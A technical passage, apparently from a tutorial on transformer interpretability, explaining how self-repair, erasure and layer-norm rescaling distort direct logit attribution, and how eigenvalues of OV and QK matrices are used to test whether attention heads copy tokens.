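Some evidence suggests that larger models also routinely cancel their own output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured the cosine similarity between consecutive layers' additions to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity averaged about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the next layer removes a fifth of what the previous one added. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated or aligned vectors.

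When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the next layer responds to the previous layer's output. Models learn this during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern. Much of the evidence on attribution, including the IOI circuit, comes from GPT-2 small, so cancellation may affect attributions in newer models more than that work suggests. However, the corrections are strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and the heads with large direct effects tend to come later.

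### Self-repair

Erasure happens in the intact model, but other discrepancies appear only when researchers remove part of it. McGrath and colleagues studied the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one layer at a time and recorded how the direct effects of all later layers changed. After they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, for example, those of layer 20 contributed much more to the logit of the model's top token. They named this the *Hydra effect*. They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less after an ablation.

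A toy model shows why ablation alone can't distinguish erasure from replacement. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the ablated component's contribution and $f$ is a later component's. In the intact model $x = u$, and ablation sets $x$ to zero. Under erasure, $f = -x$, so $y$ is zero before and after the ablation. Under replacement, $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is zero, so $y$ stays at $u$. The total effect of the ablation is zero in both cases, although the component's net contribution to the intact model's output is zero under erasure and $u$ under replacement.

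In the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Most of the response came from attention when McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers, and almost all of it came from MLP layers when they ablated layer 23. Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

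Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and ablation reduces this to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. A negative value for a head with a positive direct effect means that later components relied on the head and now perform worse.

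Rushing and Nanda ablated every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average the repair was partial. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, so no fixed correction factor can recover a head's direct effect from its total effect. For a single head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, in which case the model predicted better without the head.

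Part of this repair, called *anti-erasure*, occurs because removing a head also stops later components from erasing its output. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output adds $-0.7x$, removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. The formula gives a self-repair of $0.7x$, although no component has replaced the head's contribution. Copy-suppression heads, which later sections cover, can erase a head's output in the same way.

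A few neurons often account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. The neurons responsible vary with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Replacement by other heads needs a different explanation. In the IOI circuit, *name mover* heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads mostly start doing so when researchers ablate the name movers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal in the residual stream, and that the earlier heads normally remove it once they have acted. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying names, which supports this idea. However, previous-token and induction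 heads did not appear to have backups, so the explanation probably applies only to some kinds of head.

### Counterweights in the intact model

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda doubted, and that the compensating components already oppose the signal before anyone removes it. They tested this on four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the logit margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

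Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Let a neuron's activation be $a$ on the statement and $a'$ on the partner, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a'-a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then corresponds to a *dose*

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information about true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly single neurons, contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

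$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. A unit that responded only to damage would instead show a flat line followed by a rise. The slope $\gamma$ was negative in 52 units, which Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin, summed over true and false statements, by 2.1 logits in the intact model and raised it by 1.1 at a dose of −1. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

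Standard ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Suppose the activation is 4 on a statement and 2 on its partner, so $m=3$ and $\Delta=-2$. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2\cdot 3/(-2)=-3$, which pushes the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average but not for every pair, and resample ablation gives a dose that depends on the sampled prompt. This may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. The evidence is narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task and selected units whose outputs relate to words such as "true" and "wrong".

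### Self-repair inside the softmax

Compensation can also happen inside a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, where the values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher ablates the attention score of the first position, the softmax shifts that weight to the second, which has the same value, and the output remains 1 unless the researcher ablates the second score too.

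Gradients, which many methods use as a fast substitute for ablation, fail for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, $a_j$ the score before the softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to $s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

In the example, $g_1=g_2=1$ and $s_3=0$, so the gradient for the first score is zero even though $g_1$ is not. Any earlier head that raised this score through the queries or keys therefore looks unimportant. This does not affect direct attribution of the attending head, which uses the attention weights from the actual run.

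Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. To address them, they estimate the effect of changing several scores together. They recompute the softmax at a higher temperature when calculating the gradient, which spreads the attention over more positions and makes it less likely that all the $g_k$ are equal. They also freeze the layer-norm divisor and correct for double counting where two inputs that depend on the same component multiply each other. On a benchmark for finding circuits, the combined method averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method with results on all the tasks. The method assumes that a change reaches all the interacting scores at once, which won't hold for every component.

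### Rescaling by layer normalisation

In the earlier example where a head with an attribution of 2 had a true direct effect of only 0.5, the gap came from the divisor of the final layer normalisation. Even a head with no heads or MLP layers after it can therefore show self-repair. Let $S$ be the divisor in the intact model and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. Constants aside, the logit is again $u\cdot x/S$, with $x$ the final stream and $u$ the token's folded unembedding vector. If the ablation changes the stream by $\Delta H$ and nothing else reacts, the new logit is

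$$\frac{u\cdot(x+\Delta H)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}\right), \qquad \Delta\text{DE}=\frac{u\cdot\Delta H}{S}$$

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 10 shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'=1.02$, the logit changes by $0.02\cdot 10 - 1.02\cdot 0.5 = -0.31$. The self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect, although the divisor changes by only about 2%. A logit difference is less sensitive because it is usually smaller than 10. With the average IOI logit difference of 3.56 in place of the logit, the self-repair would be $0.02\cdot(3.56-0.5)$, or about 0.06.

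Components tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the residual stream and shrinks the divisor. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank ($S/S' > 1$) on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. In this model, a layer's MLP does not receive the output of that layer's heads, so only the normalisation could have caused the rise.

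Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, but the figure is rough. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect. They clipped these ratios to between 0% and 100%, because the raw values were too extreme to average usefully, and then averaged them over the tokens with the largest direct effects. The figure is therefore a share of the direct effect, and it depends on the clipping. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change to normalisation in the three neurons they checked. The two figures are compatible, because replacing one neuron's activation with another natural value need not reduce the residual stream's norm as removing a whole head does.

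Keeping the normalization divisor at its original value during the ablation prevents this rescaling. The difference between runs with and without the fixed divisor measures the rescaling. Avoiding zero ablation also helps, because zero ablation usually changes the residual stream's length the most.

Later layers can rescale a head's contribution in the intact model too. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update into a part parallel to the stream and a part perpendicular to it:

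$$x_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,x + \Delta_\perp$$

If $\alpha=-0.1$, the parallel part shrinks every earlier contribution by 10%. A head's projection ratio then falls even if no component targets that head.

He and colleagues found that models are much less sensitive to the part of an attention update that is parallel to the residual stream than to the perpendicular part. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands, while removing the parallel part did comparatively little damage. One likely reason is that normalisation divides out the stream's length before each component reads it. A small, uniform drop in projection ratios across heads is therefore weaker evidence of erasure than a drop in only one head's ratio.

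### Directions the unembedding barely reads

Direct attribution can also miss a component entirely. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied this in Llama 2 using *logit spectroscopy*. This method uses the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to divide the residual stream into perpendicular directions. Each direction's singular value is the length of the change in the logits when the stream moves one unit in that direction. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values *dark*, which is 256 of 5,120 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

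A component that writes only in dark directions has an attribution close to zero for every token, but later heads can still read what it wrote. Cancedda found from the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model that some heads can write mainly into this dark subspace. Cancedda then tested whether dark signals matter by filtering them out of the 13-billion-parameter model on 405 prompts. Removing them from the MLP output of layer 3 greatly increased the loss.

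That MLP layer writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the special token that begins every text. Heads with nothing relevant to move then attend to this token, which researchers call an *attention sink*, and copy content that hardly affects the logits. Without the dark vector, the token no longer works as a sink. When Cancedda filtered out dark signals during text generation, the model often fell into repetition, possibly because its heads copied too much from other tokens.

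Two further experiments located the effect at the first token. Cancedda swapped the dark part of the stream between prompts, which changes every position except the first, because the first token's stream is the same in every prompt. The swap caused no special damage, but filtering out the dark directions at the first token alone did. Most other directions mattered less. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed a different 25% after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

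The clearest example is an MLP layer. For heads, the weights show only that some can write dark signals. A head with an attribution near zero may therefore still affect the output, so researchers also need to measure its total effect.

### Checking an attribution

The easiest check is to vary the prompts, especially the correct answers. Janiak and colleagues recommend this because a head that writes nearly the same vector on every text will favour the right token on some prompts and the wrong one on others, so its apparent contribution tends to cancel out when averaged across prompts.

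Next, one can replace the head's input with unrelated text and recompute its attribution. If the attribution remains, as it did for L0H2, the head's contribution to the answer doesn't depend on the prompt's content.

The third check is to compare a head's direct effect with its total effect and find the source of any gap. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.8, so self-repair is 1.2. If the direct effects of later heads together rise by 0.5 and those of later MLP layers by 0.4, the remaining 0.3 comes from the divisor. Direct effects in the intact model help distinguish erasure from replacement. A later component whose direct effect was negative and moved towards zero after ablation was probably erasing the head's output, while one whose effect was near zero and became positive was probably replacing it. Blocking the path between the two components,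 as Janiak and colleagues did, can confirm erasure.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely reasons | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Similar | Little net compensation | Replace the head's input |
| Large | Much smaller | Erasure, replacement or rescaling | Freeze the divisor, then compare later components' direct effects |
| Near zero | Large | Later components use the output, possibly through dark directions | Block the paths to later heads one at a time |

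If heads back each other up, researchers have to ablate them together. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, took this to an extreme in Pythia-410M by switching off all attention outputs, or all MLP outputs, from a chosen layer to the end, so no later component of the same type could compensate. Without attention, the model's original top token usually stayed near the top, especially when suppression began late. Without the MLP layers, its rank fell by several orders of magnitude when suppression began early. The paper gives detailed results for only two prompts, though it reports qualitatively similar behaviour on others. Switching off so many layers also takes the model far from its normal operation, so the result is exploratory.

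The precision these checks need depends on their purpose. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair seldom hides the main heads of a circuit. It is more likely to affect borderline heads, which researchers may wrongly include or leave out.

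## Eigenvalues of the OV matrix as a test for copying

Unlike a head's direct logit attribution, its weights are the same for every prompt. Multiplying its OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives the head's direct effect on the logits for each token it could attend to. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix indicate whether the head tends to copy.

### One matrix from tokens to logits

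Represent a token $s$ by a column of zeros with a single 1 in row $s$. Multiplying this column by the embedding, the OV matrix and the unembedding in turn gives logits, so the whole chain is one matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M = W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

The entry $M_{ts}$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$ with weight 1. The formula ignores layer normalisation and assumes that the stream at the attended position contains only the embedding of $s$.

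The diagonal entry $M_{ss}$ is the effect of attending to token $s$ on that token's own logit, so a head that copies should have mostly positive diagonal entries. Some copying appears off the diagonal, however, because the same word can be tokenised in different ways. Tokenisers often store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

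### What an eigenvalue says about a group of tokens

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. An eigenvector $v$ of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ only rescales, so $Mv=\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, the combination raises its own logits. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two groups of tokens. When $\lambda$ is positive, each group raises its own logits and lowers the other group's.

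Take a head that acts only on "he" and "she":

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Attending to "he" raises the logit of "he" by 1 and lowers that of "she" by 1, and attending to "she" does the reverse. The matrix maps $(1,-1)$ to $(2,-2)$, so the eigenvalue for this combination is 2. It maps $(1,1)$ to zero because the two effects cancel. Flipping every sign in the matrix gives a head that lowers the logit of whichever word it attends to, and the eigenvalue 2 becomes −2.

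Complex eigenvalues come in pairs $a\pm bi$, and each pair belongs to a plane of token combinations that the matrix rotates and rescales. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the weekday after the one it attends to, so "Monday" raises "Tuesday" and "Sunday" raises "Monday". Applying this matrix seven times returns every weekday to itself, so the eigenvalues are the seven solutions of $\lambda^7=1$, evenly spaced around a circle. One solution is 1, and its eigenvector is an equal mix of all seven days, which means that weekdays as a group promote weekdays as a group. The other six are complex. The seven eigenvalues sum to zero, which fits the fact that no day raises its own logit.

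### The copying score

The copying score condenses the eigenvalues into one number:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The magnitude of a complex eigenvalue is $|a+bi|=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The imaginary parts cancel within each conjugate pair, so the score is a real number between −1 and 1. The "he" and "she" head scores $2/2=1$, and the weekday head scores $0/7=0$.

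The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues always equals its *trace*, the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i = \operatorname{tr}(M) = \sum_s M_{ss}$$

The numerator is therefore the sum of every token's effect on its own logit, and a positive score means this effect is positive on average. The denominator removes the overall scale, so multiplying the matrix by ten doesn't change the score. A head can therefore score 1 and still write too little to matter.

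The score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes, so large eigenvalues count for more. With eigenvalues 6, −1 and −1, the score is $4/8=0.5$, although only one in three is positive. A complex eigenvalue at an angle $\theta$ from the positive real axis contributes its real part, $|\lambda|\cos\theta$, so the score is the average of $\cos\theta$ weighted by magnitude. Some papers describe the score as a count instead. Ferrando and colleagues call it the number of positive real eigenvalues. Adhikari calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues but reports a value of −0.65 for one QK matrix, and a fraction of eigenvalues cannot be negative.

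### Reducing the problem to 64 by 64

Finding the eigenvalues of a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix directly would be very slow. The OV matrix passes everything through the head's small internal vector, typically of 64 numbers, and this allows a shortcut. Split the product at that point:

$$M = AB, \qquad A = W_U W_O, \qquad B = W_V W_E$$

Here $A$ is 50,000 by 64 and $B$ is 64 by 50,000. Multiplied in the opposite order, they give a matrix $BA$ of only 64 by 64, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose $ABv=\lambda v$ with $\lambda\neq0$. Multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

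$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv)$$

so $Bv$ is an eigenvector of $BA$ with the same eigenvalue. It can't be zero, because then $ABv$ would be zero too. The same argument works in the other direction. The other 49,936 or more eigenvalues of $M$ are zero and add nothing to either sum in the score. The "he" and "she" matrix is a small example. It is the column $(1,-1)$ times the row $(1,-1)$, and multiplying the row by the column gives the single number $1+1=2$.

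*ReDeEP* (2024), which introduces a method for detecting when a model's answer departs from the documents supplied to it, rejects the exact score because it takes too much computation for large models. It instead ranks heads by the absolute value of the trace and by rough bounds on the eigenvalues. The identity makes this substitute unnecessary. The substitute also has a flaw, because a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it attends to can rank as high on the trace criterion as one that copies them.

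The identity applies to eigenvalues and traces but not to the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, if $A$ is the column $(1,0)$ and $B$ is the row $(0,1)$, then $AB$ has a norm of 1, while $BA$ is zero. The error that Elhage and colleagues later corrected in their measure of composition arose because their software reordered the factors while computing this norm.

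### Ten of twelve heads

A score is informative only when compared with a baseline. Elhage and colleagues compared trained heads with Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are spread symmetrically between positive and negative, and many are complex, so its score should be near zero. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, but they found that with random weights its eigenvalues looked much like those of a Ginibre matrix.

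In a trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, and the largest entries of their matrices also suggested copying. In the two-layer model, every induction head had a strongly positive OV score, as the theory of induction requires. Olsson and colleagues later found that the score correlated well with their behavioural measure of copying in small attention-only models.

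Elhage and colleagues regarded positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because random weights rarely produce them, but not as proof that a head copies in every reasonable sense. They also doubted that copying has a single definition. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. These heads help the model choose pronouns and verb forms but don't repeat any particular token.

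### A perfect score for a head that suppresses a token

Their main mathematical reservation was that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of a token it reads. Suppose a head acts on two tokens and leaves the rest of the vocabulary unchanged:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2.5\\-1.5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The trace is 2 and the determinant is $-3+3.75=0.75$, so the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2-2\lambda+0.75=0$. They are 0.5 and 1.5, and the copying score is 1. But in the first column, attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and the second token's by 1.5, so both become less probable relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Attending to the second token raises its own logit by 3, so the average effect on the attended token's own logit is still positive.

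The cause is that the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular. They are $(5,3)$ for the eigenvalue 0.5 and $(1,1)$ for 1.5, only 14 degrees apart. To express the first token in terms of two such similar vectors, one has to subtract one large vector from another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=0.5\begin{pmatrix}5\\3\end{pmatrix}-1.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix halves the first part and multiplies the second by 1.5. The subtracted part now outweighs the other, and the result is $(1.25,\,0.75)-(2.25,\,2.25)=(-1,\,-1.5)$.

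This can't happen in a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular and of length 1. Its diagonal entries are then $M_{ss}=\sum_i\lambda_i v_{i,s}^2$, where $v_{i,s}$ is the entry of eigenvector $i$ for token $s$, so a diagonal entry can be negative only if some eigenvalue is. But training doesn't force $M$ to be symmetric. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) infers from positive real eigenvalues that an OV matrix is symmetric and positive definite, but the example above shows that this doesn't follow.

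A head that has no effect on the probabilities can also get a high score. If every entry of $M$ is 1, the head adds the same constant to every logit whatever it attends to. The only nonzero eigenvalue equals the size of the vocabulary, so the score is 1. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding from all its rows before computing $M$ removes any contribution that is the same for every logit.

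### Negative copying heads

A score near −1 suggests that a head writes the negative of what it reads. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, found such heads in a small model trained on numbers. Its inputs were sequences of vectors with 40 entries, each a fixed multiple of the one before plus a fixed offset:

$$a_n = c\,a_{n-1} + d$$

The model had to predict the next vector without being given $c$ or $d$. It had three layers with eight heads each and reached a mean squared error of 0.0001.

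Nearly all the heads in the first layer attend to the previous vector. Together they add roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times that vector to the residual stream, a crude estimate of the answer that tends to be too large. Heads in the last layer attend to vectors similar to the one at the current position. Their OV matrices resemble a negative identity matrix, and their eigenvalue scores are those of negative copying heads, so they subtract what they attend to. Their direct attributions are negative, meaning that they move the prediction away from the correct output, but Bhargav and Gu conjecture that they correct the first layer's overestimate. If so, the prediction depends on them.

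A negative head's function depends on where it attends as well as on its OV score. It suppresses tokens from the context when it attends to earlier positions, and removes content from the residual stream at its own position when it attends to itself. Elhage and colleagues based their suggestion about erasure partly on heads that attended to their own position and had large negative eigenvalues in the OV matrix itself.

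### Testing tokens one at a time

Two simpler tests don't require eigenvectors. The first is to count the positive entries on the diagonal of $M$, which correspond to tokens that raise their own logit. The second is to check, for each column of $M$, whether the attended token is among the $k$ tokens whose logits rise most. Setting $k$ above 1 allows for near-duplicates, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space.

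Both tests detect the problem in the two-token example, where one token suppresses itself. Computing the diagonal takes only one short dot product per token, but the top-$k$ test must compute every column it examines. Elhage and colleagues found that both tests broadly agreed with the eigenvalues in their models, but they considered none of the measures fully robust.

The top-$k$ test can also detect heads that suppress the tokens they attend to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) applied it to head L10H7 of GPT-2 small and found that, for 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. The figure was 78.24% on ordinary text, in cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

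### Testing for named relations

The weekday head has a simple and consistent effect, but its copying score is zero because it maps each token to a different one. The score would have the same limitation for a head that maps countries to their capitals.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the top-$k$ test to such cases with a method they call MAPS. For a relation $R$, they collect a set $D_R$ of token pairs $(s,t)$, such as "France" and "Paris", and compute

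$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{\text{number of pairs in } D_R \text{ with } t \text{ among the top } k \text{ tokens for } s}{\text{number of pairs in } D_R}$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. Copying uses a stricter $k$ of 1 or 3. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. Replacing $M$ with $-M$ tests whether the head suppresses the relation's targets.

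They scored every head of six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B, on 20 relations covering knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. Between 20% and 36% of the heads they classified suppress the targets of at least one relation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

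To check the scores against behaviour, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last position. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the weight-based score and this behavioural score was 0.95 for copying names, 0.85 for capitals and 0.73 for copying in general. For finding a word's last letter it was 0.36, rising to 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself. The tokens a head promotes can therefore depend on context that its OV matrix doesn't include.

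Elhelo and Geva then set the outputs of up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero and measured accuracy on questions that require that relation. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads. They also tested how removing the relation's heads affected performance on unrelated tasks. The table gives some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Intact | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removal |
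|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |

For capitals and names, the damage is specific to the relation. For comparatives, performance on other tasks also drops, so some of those heads have a more general function. Zero ablation may exaggerate the damage, and the random heads are an imperfect comparison because relation heads are concentrated in the middle and upper layers. In the Llama-3.1 models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded those in both comparisons.

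The method also shows how much the operation encoded in a head's weights can differ from the head's role in a given task. In GPT-2 small, it correctly classified the heads that Wang and colleagues had found to copy or suppress names in IOI sentences. It also found 25 more heads with similar operations that were missing from earlier analyses, though these may play no part in processing IOI sentences.

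Because a list of relations can only reveal functions that someone thought to include, Elhelo and Geva also searched without one. For each head, they chose the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most, listed the five tokens that the head promotes most for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "year" to "decade". In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether a pattern was present.

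### When raw embeddings are the wrong input

All these tests need a vector to represent each token. The raw embedding is exact only for heads in the first layer, and even there it leaves out position vectors. A head in layer 10 reads a residual stream to which ten layers of heads and MLPs have added their outputs. If it responds mainly to those outputs, its response to the raw embedding may not predict its behaviour well.

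A common remedy is to pass each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer and use the result, called the *effective embedding*. McDougall and colleagues used it for L10H7. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same approach for *successor heads*, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "one" into "two" and rely on a numerical structure in the first MLP's output. The eigenvalue shortcut still works, because the effective embeddings form a fixed matrix that can replace $W_E$. However, only single tokens now have an exact meaning as inputs, because the MLP is nonlinear and its output for a mixture of tokens is not the same mixture of its outputs for the individual tokens.

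Effective embeddings still omit information that earlier heads moved from other positions. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) instead uses the residual stream from real prompts, taken at the last token after the first MLP layer. It multiplies this vector by a head's OV matrix, applies the unembedding, and counts how often a chosen token, such as the next number in a sequence, ranks in the top five. This test requires running the model, and its result depends on the prompts.

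The unembedding can also be a poor choice for reading a head's output. Early heads often write information for later layers rather than for the logits, which may explain why Elhelo and Geva found few relations in early layers. Bhargav and Gu had a similar problem with the first-layer heads they studied, whose OV matrices don't look like identity matrices even though the heads' output on actual stream vectors is close to a multiple of the input ($R^2=0.83$). The heads copy within the space that the embedding uses but also write much else outside it, and the component of the output outside that space was on average 84% as long as the whole output.

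### OV matrices that nearly reproduce themselves

One can avoid choosing an embedding by studying the OV matrix alone, as a map from the residual stream to itself. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, asked what happens when such a matrix acts twice. For some heads, the result is almost the original matrix times a number:

$$W_{OV}^2 \approx \alpha\,W_{OV}$$

If this holds exactly, every eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^2=\alpha\lambda$, so it is either 0 or $\alpha$. The eigenvalue score of the OV matrix alone would then be 1 for positive $\alpha$ and −1 for negative $\alpha$. Since $W_{OV}^2 = W_O\,(W_V W_O)\,W_V$, the relation holds exactly when the small matrix $W_V W_O$ is $\alpha$ times the identity, provided $W_O$ and $W_V$ have full rank. Applying $W_V$ to the head's output would then give back the internal vector that produced it, multiplied by $\alpha$.

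Feng and Li measured how closely heads follow this rule using the squared cosine between $W_{OV}^2$ and $W_{OV}$, with both matrices flattened into vectors. They examined 15,936 heads in six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters. Only 4% to 8% of the heads in each model reached 0.9. When they paired each head's output matrix with another head's value matrix from the same layer, no pair reached 0.9.

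In nine models, Feng and Li randomly reoriented the map between the directions each head reads and those it writes, while keeping its singular values and both sets of directions. The median squared cosine over all heads fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001. The pattern therefore depends on an alignment between $W_V$ and $W_O$ that the models learn in training, and neither low rank nor the strength of the weights can explain it.

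The rule doesn't imply that a head copies tokens. Consider

$$W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix equals its own square, so $\alpha=1$ and its score is 1, but it maps $(0,1)$ to the perpendicular vector $(1,0)$. In the three largest models, 69% to 76% of the heads that follow the rule closely have a negative $\alpha$, so they would reverse the sign of their own output if they read it back. Feng and Li did not test whether the models' predictions depend on this property. A head never applies its OV matrix twice in succession within one pass, so the rule describes the geometry of the weights and doesn't yet help attribute a behaviour to a head.

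## Eigenvalues of the QK matrix: matching, direction and position

An OV matrix turns one vector into another, so its eigenvectors are inputs that come back rescaled. The QK matrix instead takes two vectors, one from the reading position and one from a candidate position, and returns a single number, the attention score. Its eigenvalues therefore need a different interpretation. If $v$ is a real eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

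$$v^{\top}W_{QK}\,v = \lambda$$

so $\lambda$ is the score that a position containing $v$ gives to another position containing $v$. A positive eigenvalue favours attention between similar vectors, and a negative one discourages it. This covers only pairs of identical vectors, however, and many heads attend between different ones, such as from a verb to its subject.

### Matching and direction

Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $T$:

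$$S=\tfrac12\left(W_{QK}+W_{QK}^{\top}\right),\qquad T=\tfrac12\left(W_{QK}-W_{QK}^{\top}\right)$$

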